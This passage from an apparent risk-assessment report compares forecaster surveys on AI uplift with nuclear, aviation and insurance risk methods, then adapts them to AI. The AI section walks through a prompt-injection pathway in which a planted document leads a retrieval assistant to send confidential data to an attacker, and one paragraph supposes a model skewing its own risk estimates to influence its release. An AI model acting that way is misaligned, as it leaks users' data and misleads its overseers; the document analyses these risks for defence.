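A later survey suggests that people don't update this way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, after August 2025, about an almost identical outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3 percent, although o3 had already met the condition and the new definition also counted outbreaks that cost a trillion dollars. The two surveys sampled different people, and some respondents may not have heard of the o3 result. Another possible explanation is that people who imagine an AI beating virologists on a test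 also imagine that AI has advanced in many other ways. If so, the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent includes the effects of that broader progress, and a risk model that used the whole rise as the uplift from one skill would overstate that skill's importance.

The median also doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. A quarter of them gave 0.005 percent or less and a quarter gave 1 percent or more, a 200-fold difference. The average probability must be higher than the median, at least about 0.33 percent, because the top quarter of answers adds at least 0.25 percentage points to it and the next quarter adds at least 0.075.

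Parry and colleagues also asked for predictions of the randomised laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, before anyone outside the trial knew the results:

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

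Forecasters have underestimated how well AI would score on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. A risk model that uses both forecasts could contain two errors that partly cancel, so correcting only the better-known one could make the model's estimate less accurate.

### A panel that keeps revising upwards

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Someone who consulted a single expert would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty, even if that expert was frank about their doubts.

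In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

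Forecasts for longer tasks show a similar pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026 on the longest software tasks that an AI system can complete 80 percent of the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

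The panel has also raised its forecasts of AI's effect on society. On a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9, the experts' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A single revision like this could be a reasonable response to news, but if a group keeps revising in the same direction, its next revision is predictable and its members should make it now. There is therefore a fairly strong case for adjusting the panel's forecasts of AI's abilities. Adjusting its forecasts of harm needs a separate argument, because harm also depends on what people do with those abilities.

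Wording can also distort a survey. For one LEAP question, panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match for reality in 2030. *A major flaw*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the institute reported these predicted shares as probabilities. Someone who is 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will pick the slow scenario gives the same answer, "30 percent", as someone who is only 51 percent sure.

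### Language models as experts

Human experts are scarce and slow, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model to simulate them. They described five imaginary cybersecurity experts and gave each description to Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with the figures for attacks without AI and step-by-step instructions for making an estimate. They then compared Claude's estimates for the ransomware model with those of the nine human experts.

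For probabilities, such as the chance that a step in the attack succeeds, the simulated experts' estimates were on average within 6 percent of the human experts' and never more than 15 percent away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, their estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiply, so if two quantities are each 70 percent too low, the total is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of what it should be, or about 11 times too low. The human experts' answers implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated experts' answers, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

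The simulated experts were also more certain than the human experts and disagreed with each other less, perhaps because five descriptions given to the same model don't produce five independent opinions. The human experts became less certain when they considered more capable AI, as they should, but the simulated experts showed no clear pattern. They sometimes predicted less danger from an AI system that could solve harder problems.

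These differences matter because eight of the nine cyber models have no human estimates of uplift. One expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the totals may be too low. However, nobody knows whether the nine experts were right, so the comparison shows only how closely the language model's answers match theirs.

Contests on questions that resolve later are a better test of accuracy. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports four quarterly contests between AI and professional forecasters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals scored higher in all four, although one gap was small enough to be chance. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the combined prediction of all users of the forecasting site Metaculus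 but remained far behind its professional forecasters. That comparison excludes systems built specifically for forecasting. Some papers claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters, but they use questions that had already resolved, so the model may already have known the answers. The same problem would undermine Cooke's seed questions, which work only if the expert doesn't know the answers.

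Using AI to estimate the risk from AI is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that the estimator and the system it assesses have the same kind of design, so they may share blind spots. If a language model's estimates leave out ways it could help a criminal, they will understate the risk from similar models. The ransomware study is an extreme case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in effect estimating how dangerous its own abilities were, because its score on one of the study's two benchmarks also represented the best hacking performance of the time.

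A more capable system might also recognise that its answers could affect whether its developer is allowed to release it, and distort those answers. There is no evidence that this happened in the ransomware study. Analysts can reduce the problem by using models from several developers, comparing some answers with human ones and scoring the estimators on questions about the near future. None of these checks would expose an error shared by people and all the models. Such an error is quite possible because the models learned from what people wrote.

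### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The gap between 3 percent and 0.4 percent would matter less if we had good reason to trust one group more. Those who side with the superforecasters argue that forecasting is a general skill. In the geopolitical tournaments that first identified superforecasters, most of the best performers in one year did well again the next, on new questions. Superforecasters also came closest to predicting the laboratory trial, though they knew less about laboratories than the virologists did. Good forecasters start from base rates, change their minds in small steps and distrust dramatic stories, and these habits should help with any question.

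The same habits could mislead superforecasters about something unprecedented. Starting from base rates works when the future resembles the past. It didn't in the case of AI, where the superforecasters made their largest errors in the 2022 tournament. They also learned their skill from questions that resolved within months or a few years, so they could see and correct their mistakes, and nobody has had that kind of practice with extinction.

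The tournament's organisers checked whether the participants who were most accurate on short-range questions tended towards one view of the long-term risks, as they should have if short-range skill carried over. The correlations were all close to zero. In the laboratory study, the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. That difference is small beside the 200-fold spread in opinion. However, 38 questions are not many for ranking individuals, and a noisy measure of skill makes a real correlation look weaker than it is. The evidence therefore can't exclude a modest link, but it does show that selecting people for their short-range accuracy would have changed the long-range estimates very little.

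Waiting for more results won't settle the matter quickly. Suppose experts gave each of many independent rare events a 3 percent chance, and superforecasters gave each a 0.4 percent chance. Each time an event didn't happen, the odds in favour of the superforecasters would rise by a factor of 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03. The odds would reach 20 to 1 only after 113 events in a row had failed to happen.

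An assessor has much better grounds for trusting experts on inputs that can soon be checked, such as the number of ransomware attacks next year or the result of the next laboratory trial. The 2022 tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

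## How nuclear power and aviation estimate rare failures

In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts on how often a power reactor would have a catastrophic accident. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission settled on around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number. Fifteen years later, it paid for an attempt to calculate the accident rate.

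The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its report number, WASH-1400. The commission (NRC) took over the project in 1975. About 60 people worked on it for three years under Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American reactors of the relevant types had then run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, so the rule of three could show only that a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown was below 1.5 percent. Rasmussen's team instead used records of pump failures, valve failures and human errors to calculate how often these would combine to melt a reactor core. Engineers now call this approach probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

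### From pumps to a core damage frequency

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and will melt without continued cooling. A fault tree starts from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the failure, they meet at an OR gate, and the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small. If all the causes must occur together, they meet at an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies the probabilities.

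In this invented example, a reactor has two emergency pumps, and either can cool the core. The pumps run on electricity from the grid or, if the grid is down, from a diesel generator. The fault tree has three gates:

- Cooling fails if there is no electricity OR both pumps fail.
- There is no electricity if the grid is down AND the generator fails.
- Both pumps fail if pump A fails AND pump B fails.

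If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But the pumps could also have common-cause failures, such as when one flood disables both or one mechanic fits the same wrong part to each. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, those failures disable both pumps in 0.1 × 0.001 of demands, or 1 in 10,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million. A third pump would help very little if the shared causes disabled it too.

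An event tree works forward from an initiating event, branching wherever a safeguard works or fails. Suppose the grid fails once in ten years and the generator fails to start once in 100 attempts. Staff then have a few hours to restore power, and fail one time in 50. Suppose also that a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the grid fails at the same moment. After a pipe break, the core heats up too fast for anyone to restore power. The last two columns give core-damage accidents per million reactor-years.

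| Path to core damage | Calculation with independent pumps | Independent pumps | A tenth of pump failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid fails, generator fails, power not restored | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.02 | 20 | 20 |
| Grid fails, both pumps fail | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Pipe breaks, grid and generator fail | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pipe breaks, both pumps fail | 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
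| Total | | 20.1 | 30.1 |

The total is the core damage frequency, which is about 1 in 50,000 reactor-years if the pumps are independent and 1 in 33,000 if they are not. As in WASH-1400, the table uses 1 for the chance that a safeguard works, because failures are rare.

Rasmussen's team analysed thousands of such paths and spent much of its effort looking for common causes. Where it couldn't measure how strongly two failures were linked, it sometimes took the geometric mean of the two extremes. For the pumps, the extremes are one in a million if the failures are independent and one in 1,000 if they always coincide, so their geometric mean is about 1 in 32,000. This compromise is about a third of the figure in the example.

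Common-cause failures happen in real plants. A book review in Astral Codex Ten (2023) describes how the main and auxiliary water supplies to the steam generators at the Davis-Besse plant both failed one night in 1985. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within twenty minutes. Two operators ran to locked rooms in the basement and restarted the pumps by hand.

### The Lewis review

WASH-1400 put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Many of the component failure rates were uncertain by a factor of three or ten in either direction. The team used Monte Carlo simulation to combine these uncertainties and concluded that its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of about five. The executive summary gave the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing 1,000 people as one in a million per year, the same as the chance that a meteor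 would kill that many.

Critics attacked these comparisons, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They couldn't tell whether its estimate was too high or too low. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, which tended to raise the estimate. It also handled common causes poorly and had probably missed some accident paths, which tended to lower it. They added that no fault tree or event tree can be proved complete.

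The nuclear industry's reviewers disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged that WASH-1400's estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and at most about four times too low. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

In a January 1979 statement to Congress, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC still allowed its staff to use the method to compare designs and accident paths.

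### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Ten weeks later, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve opened and failed to close, letting cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

WASH-1400 had identified all the main elements of the accident. It found that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances that force a reactor to shut down) contributed heavily to the risk. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, and six months before the accident Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

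The accident was harder to reconcile with the study's total. Lewis and colleagues counted about 300 reactor-years of operation by the largest American power reactors. The chance of a meltdown in that time was 1.5 percent at the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and about 7 percent at 1 in 4,000, the top of the error band.

In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled its emergency generators and flooded its electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Analysts had long known that a reactor without any electricity was in great danger, but they had given too little weight to the possibility that one event could cut all power to several reactors at once.

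Suppose that in the invented example, a tsunami floods the generator and prevents repairs once in 1,000 years. That adds 1,000 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, about 33 times the total in the last column of the table. An analyst who overlooked tsunamis would greatly underestimate the risk of core damage, even with perfect estimates of every pump failure.

The NRC report *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) describes two complaints about PRAs that followed the Fukushima accident. Critics said that PRAs had not predicted the accident, and that they gave much lower accident rates than the historical record. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, thought the first complaint was based on a misunderstanding of the method and the second on an oversimplified analysis. His response to the first complaint is reasonable,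 because a PRA estimates how often kinds of accident will happen and cannot predict which one will happen next. But a PRA does need to include the kinds of accident that contribute most to the risk.

### Computed rates against the record

By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. The observed accident rate depends on what counts as one accident.

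| What the analyst counts | Number | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 5,000 reactor-years |
| Reactors that melted down in those accidents | 5 | 3,000 reactor-years |
| All core damage, including at early plants | 8 | 1,900 reactor-years |

Rose and Sweeting estimate one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, which corresponds to four accidents in about 14,800 reactor-years. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly one accident per 1,450 reactor-years to one per 13,600.

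According to Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, PRAs of American plants now typically give a core damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 per year. At that rate worldwide, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 0.15 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 2,000. At WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000, that chance rises to 4 percent. The top of WASH-1400's error band implies 3.75 accidents, which is close to the actual number.

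The comparison is partly unfair to today's American plants, because Chernobyl had a different design and no Western-style containment building, and operators around the world made changes after each accident. American reactors alone had one meltdown in roughly 4,000 reactor-years, which is too little evidence to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. Rasmussen's team had expected reactors to become safer with experience, but Rose and Sweeting found that experience had little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used.

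Some of the optimism comes from the assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, objects that PRAs assume plants always follow the safety rules, although regulators record more than a thousand violations a year. It adds that PRAs omit design faults and ageing, and underestimate how often workers make mistakes. WASH-1400 checked the design of selected components and adjusted some failure rates, so the criticism only partly applies to it. But nearly all these omissions would make the computed rate too low.

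The lowest estimates are the hardest to trust. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by an anti-nuclear group, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana on two manufacturers' claims that their reactors would have one core-damage accident in 1.6 million and two million reactor-years, respectively. Confirming the first rate by the rule of three would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or about 11,000 years for the world's roughly 440 reactors. In a later study of five plants, the NRC advised caution about computed frequencies below 1 in 100,000, because a PRA omits some events.

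### Safety goals and the value of the ranking

Under goals the NRC adopted in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk its neighbours already face of dying in an accident, or of dying of cancer. About 50 in 100,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so Johnson puts the first limit at 5 in 10 million per year. The cancer limit is 2 in a million.

Showing that a plant meets these goals requires estimating how much radiation would escape and where the wind would carry it. The NRC therefore added two simpler goals, a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year and a large early release frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year. If all 440 reactors just met the first goal, there would be a core-damage accident somewhere about every 23 years on average. None of the goals is legally binding, and designers of the reactors now operating had to satisfy fixed engineering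 rules instead. For example, a plant must survive a specified accident even if its most important safety component fails.

Defenders of PRA argue that finding a plant's weak points is more useful than calculating its total risk. In *Modeling the Risk of U.S. Offshore Oil & Gas Exploration-Well Drilling*, Boyer, Cross and colleagues (2018) credit WASH-1400 with showing that core damage was more likely than many people had supposed but would usually do less harm. WASH-1400 also uncovered accident paths that the fixed rules had missed. Lewis and colleagues note that engineers had already corrected the valve problem that contributed most to meltdown risk in one type of reactor.

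Engineers use two measures to rank the parts of a plant. The Fussell-Vesely measure is roughly the share of the total risk that involves a part's failure. In the example with shared pump failures, the generator's share is 20 out of 30.1, or 66 percent. Risk achievement worth is how many times higher the total risk would be without the part. If the generator never started, the total would rise to about 2,010 per million reactor-years, so the generator's risk achievement worth is about 67. An engineer with money for one improvement should buy a second generator, preferably of a different make and in a different building.

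If every failure rate in the table were ten times too low, the total could be badly wrong while the ranking hardly changed. That stability is a strong argument for PRA, but the model has to include the right dependencies. Pump failures account for only 0.5 percent of the risk if the pumps fail independently, but a third if a tenth of their failures are shared. Leaving tsunamis out of the model could also lead the engineer to put the second generator in the same basement as the first.

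### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators start from an acceptable accident rate and divide it among an aircraft's possible failures. European regulators explain the calculation in the guidance published with their rule on aircraft systems. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. A new design should do no worse, so all its systems together may cause at most one such accident per ten million flight hours. The regulators arbitrarily assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the allowance equally among them means that each may occur at most once per billion flight hours.

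A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, will fly 90 million hours. At the limit, each type of catastrophic failure has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that fleet. If all 100 types were at the limit, the fleet would have about nine such accidents on average. Less serious failures have looser limits. A failure that greatly reduces safety margins may happen at most once in ten million hours, and one that significantly increases the crew's workload at most once in 100,000.

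Manufacturers show that they meet these limits with fault trees and failure data, so common causes are again the main weakness. If an aircraft had three hydraulic systems that each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, all three would fail in the same hour once in a trillion hours. In 1989, the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. More than 100 of the 296 people on board died.

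Regulators therefore don't rely on the calculated number alone. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines, and found a similar mix of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five.

Software doesn't fit easily into a fault tree. Unlike the parts of a pump, a program doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the first day and cause a failure whenever the program receives the inputs that trigger them. To calculate a failure rate, engineers would have to know how often those inputs occur, but if they knew which inputs they were, they would fix the faults. Testing can't provide the rate either, because it would take the billions of hours that Butler and Finelli calculated.

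Certification instead depends on how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The industry's standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and people other than the developers must check many of them. Testers must show, for instance, that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. If a program acts only when two conditions are true, that takes three tests: one with both true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true.

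Meeting Level A does not prove that software fails less than once in a billion hours, and under the standard, engineers may not treat a level as a failure rate. Careful development mainly helps ensure that a program does what its specification requires. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software followed its specification, which let it act on a single faulty sensor. Boeing had rated this malfunction as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds.

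### Storms and cyberattacks

Insurers estimate their losses from storms and earthquakes with catastrophe models. One part generates thousands of years of simulated storms, another holds the location and construction of the insured buildings, and a third estimates the damage to each building from the wind or water. The last applies the policy terms. If losses exceed $1 billion in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the yearly chance of such a loss is 1 percent. Repeating the count for other amounts gives the curve that Kaplan and Garrick preferred to a single expected value.

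The simulated storms have to match about a century of weather records, so these models have a firmer basis than most PRAs. They can still leave out an important cause of damage. When Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, much of the damage came from flooding after the levees failed, and the models of the time had largely ignored such flooding. Models of terrorist attacks can calculate the damage from a bomb in a given street, but modellers have to rely mostly on expert judgement to estimate the number of attacks.

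Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for splitting the risk of a cyberattack into parts that an analyst can estimate. In an invented example, criminals come across a company's login page 200 times a year and attack it 5 percent of the time, or ten times a year. One attack in ten succeeds, so the company expects one loss a year. Each loss costs $400,000 in repairs, and one in five also leads to $2 million in fines and lawsuits. The expected yearly loss is $400,000 + 0.2 × $2 million, or $800,000.

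Analysts using FAIR enter ranges instead of single numbers and run a Monte Carlo simulation. But FAIR has no equivalent of the nuclear industry's records on pumps and valves. It defines vulnerability as the chance that an attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defence, and nobody has a reliable scale for measuring either.

### Events without precedent

A physical calculation can sometimes replace failure records. In 1942, physicists preparing to build the atomic bomb worried that an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* describes how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others checked whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it.

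If nitrogen nuclei in very hot air fused, they would release energy, but hot air also radiates energy away. The reaction could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. In a 1946 report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller assumed that nitrogen reacted about as readily as it plausibly could, and still found that the loss was greater at every temperature they considered. But they recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

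Their result was a safety margin, not a probability. The writer Pearl Buck later reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance of disaster had exceeded about three in a million. But no one could have calculated that chance from the energy gained and lost without also estimating how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

Weapons physicists did make a serious mistake a few years later. They predicted that the Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb in 1954 would produce an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it produced one equivalent to 15 million. Most of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-7, which they had expected to contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the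 boat's crew died.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such mistakes. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument for its safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the calculated chance of a disaster is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the calculated figure, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish between errors in the theory, in the model that applies it and in the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test, the theory was sound, but the model left out an important reaction.

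The same formula applies to the manufacturer's claim of one core-damage accident in two million reactor-years. If there is a 1 percent chance that the PRA omits something important, and the true rate in that case is 1 in 4,000, the overall rate is about 1 in 335,000, six times the manufacturer's figure.

A flawed argument doesn't make a disaster likely. If other evidence put the chance at one in a million without the one-in-a-billion argument, the total would be two in a billion. The result depends heavily on P(X | not A), which is usually a matter of judgement. Someone could make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a high value, so that choice needs defending as much as the original calculation does.

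A second argument for safety can lower the total estimated risk if it rests on different grounds. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once, and that cosmic rays had been hitting dense stars at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying them. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, provided their errors are independent. If a tenth of the errors are shared, for example because both arguments rely on the same mistaken theory, the chance that both are flawed is about 1 in 10,000, as with the two pumps.

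## Engineering risk methods applied to AI

Engineers and AI researchers have adapted several risk methods from older industries, although language models have no mechanical parts such as pumps and valves, and no decades of failure records. One method is a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that produces rough probabilities. Others help analysts find hazards or help developers argue that a system is safe enough to use.

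### PRA for AI

A nuclear analyst can start from a plan of the reactor. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, start from a list of the AI system's features instead, because nobody can split a modern AI system into parts with separate failure rates. The features fall into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning or using other programs
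- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of biology or hacking
- affordances, meaning the access and resources around the system, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, meaning the parts of society or nature that could suffer, such as people's privacy

The full list has about 60 features. For each one, the assessor imagines it at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and works out what new harm would become possible. A system can cause harm by doing something well, such as inventing an effective scam, or badly, such as mismanaging a power plant because it gets cause and effect wrong. It can also cause harm through a mix of the two, for example by carrying out plans skilfully while foreseeing side effects poorly. Assessors with more time also look for features that are dangerous together, but 60 features make 1,770 pairs, so few teams could study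 every pair closely.

The assessor then traces a pathway from a feature to a harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant answers questions by searching a store of documents, some of which come from outside. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. Wisakanto and colleagues give no numbers for this pathway, so the ones below are invented. They cover one year.

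| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants a document | 0.5 |
| The assistant adds it to the store | 0.4 |
| The assistant retrieves it and follows the instructions | 0.1 |
| No safeguard stops the message | 0.2 |

Test results can help estimate the probability of a step in a risk model, but assessors should adjust them for real conditions. If testers posing as attackers got an AI assistant to follow planted instructions 30 percent of the time, an assessor might estimate 10 percent for real attackers because the testers knew the system unusually well.

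Multiplying the four steps gives 0.004, or a 1 in 250 chance of a leak that year. Suppose half of such leaks would cost $10 million to $200 million, one in twenty would cost $200 million to $7 billion, and the rest would cost less than $10 million. The chance of a leak in the first range is then 1 in 500, and the chance of one in the second is 1 in 5,000. The assessor puts each chance into a band that spans a factor of ten and looks up a risk level from 0 to 9:

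| Chance in the period | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
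| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in a trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One death counts as roughly $10 million of damage, so the first three columns also start at $10 million, $200 million and $7 billion. Both kinds of leak come out at level 3. (No band covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, which is where aviation's target of one in a billion would fall.)

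Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would look more precise than they are. If the assessor had used the testers' 30 percent, both chances would have tripled, but both leaks would still be at level 3.

Assessors also work backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. For this leak to happen, the assistant must be able to read confidential records and send messages outside the company. Removing either ability would block this pathway, however many poisoned documents got in. Working backwards can also reveal other routes to the same harm, such as an employee copying the assistant's answer into a public forum.

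The levels roughly follow expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of killing one person and a 1 in 35 million chance of killing 3.5 million people both amount to 0.1 expected deaths, and both are level 4. Assessors also record likelihood and severity separately, so readers who share Kaplan and Garrick's distrust of multiplying the two can consider each on its own.

When several pathways involve the same group of features, the summary gives only the highest level, so that minor risks don't dilute a serious one. But this can hide risks that add up. Thirty independent pathways that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 20 people are all at level 3. The chance that at least one happens is about 1.5 percent, which would be level 5. The accompanying spreadsheet counts the scenarios in each cell of the matrix, so a reader could add up the risks.

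If members of a team disagree widely, they compare their assumptions and keep the highest estimate that still seems justified. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it biases the results upwards by an unknown amount, which is a drawback when weighing the risk against the system's benefits. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that two teams may assign different levels to an unprecedented harm.

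### Accidents without a broken part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older way to find hazards, engineers list a system's parts, the ways each could fail and what would follow. They usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to set priorities. For example, a filter that blocks questions about explosives might miss questions in Welsh. If engineers scored that failure 8, 4 and 7, its priority would be 224 out of 1,000. FMEA suits the filters and identity checks around a language model, but engineers examine the parts one at a time, so they can miss failures that arise from how the parts interact. The scores are also only rankings, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4.

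Accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report that accidents of modern aircraft have come from faulty safety requirements, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, and never from a failure to check that the system met those requirements.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, in which people or machines give commands and receive feedback. They work in four stages:

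1. List the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or to apply it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out how each of these could come about.

In an invented example, an AI developer's security staff can suspend customers' accounts. They could cause harm by leaving a criminal's account open, suspending a hospital's account by mistake, suspending an account only after an attack is over, or restoring an account too soon. They might act too late because alerts go first to the sales team, which waits for more evidence to avoid losing a customer. The alerts, the staff and the suspension button all work as designed, so an FMEA of each would probably find nothing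 wrong.

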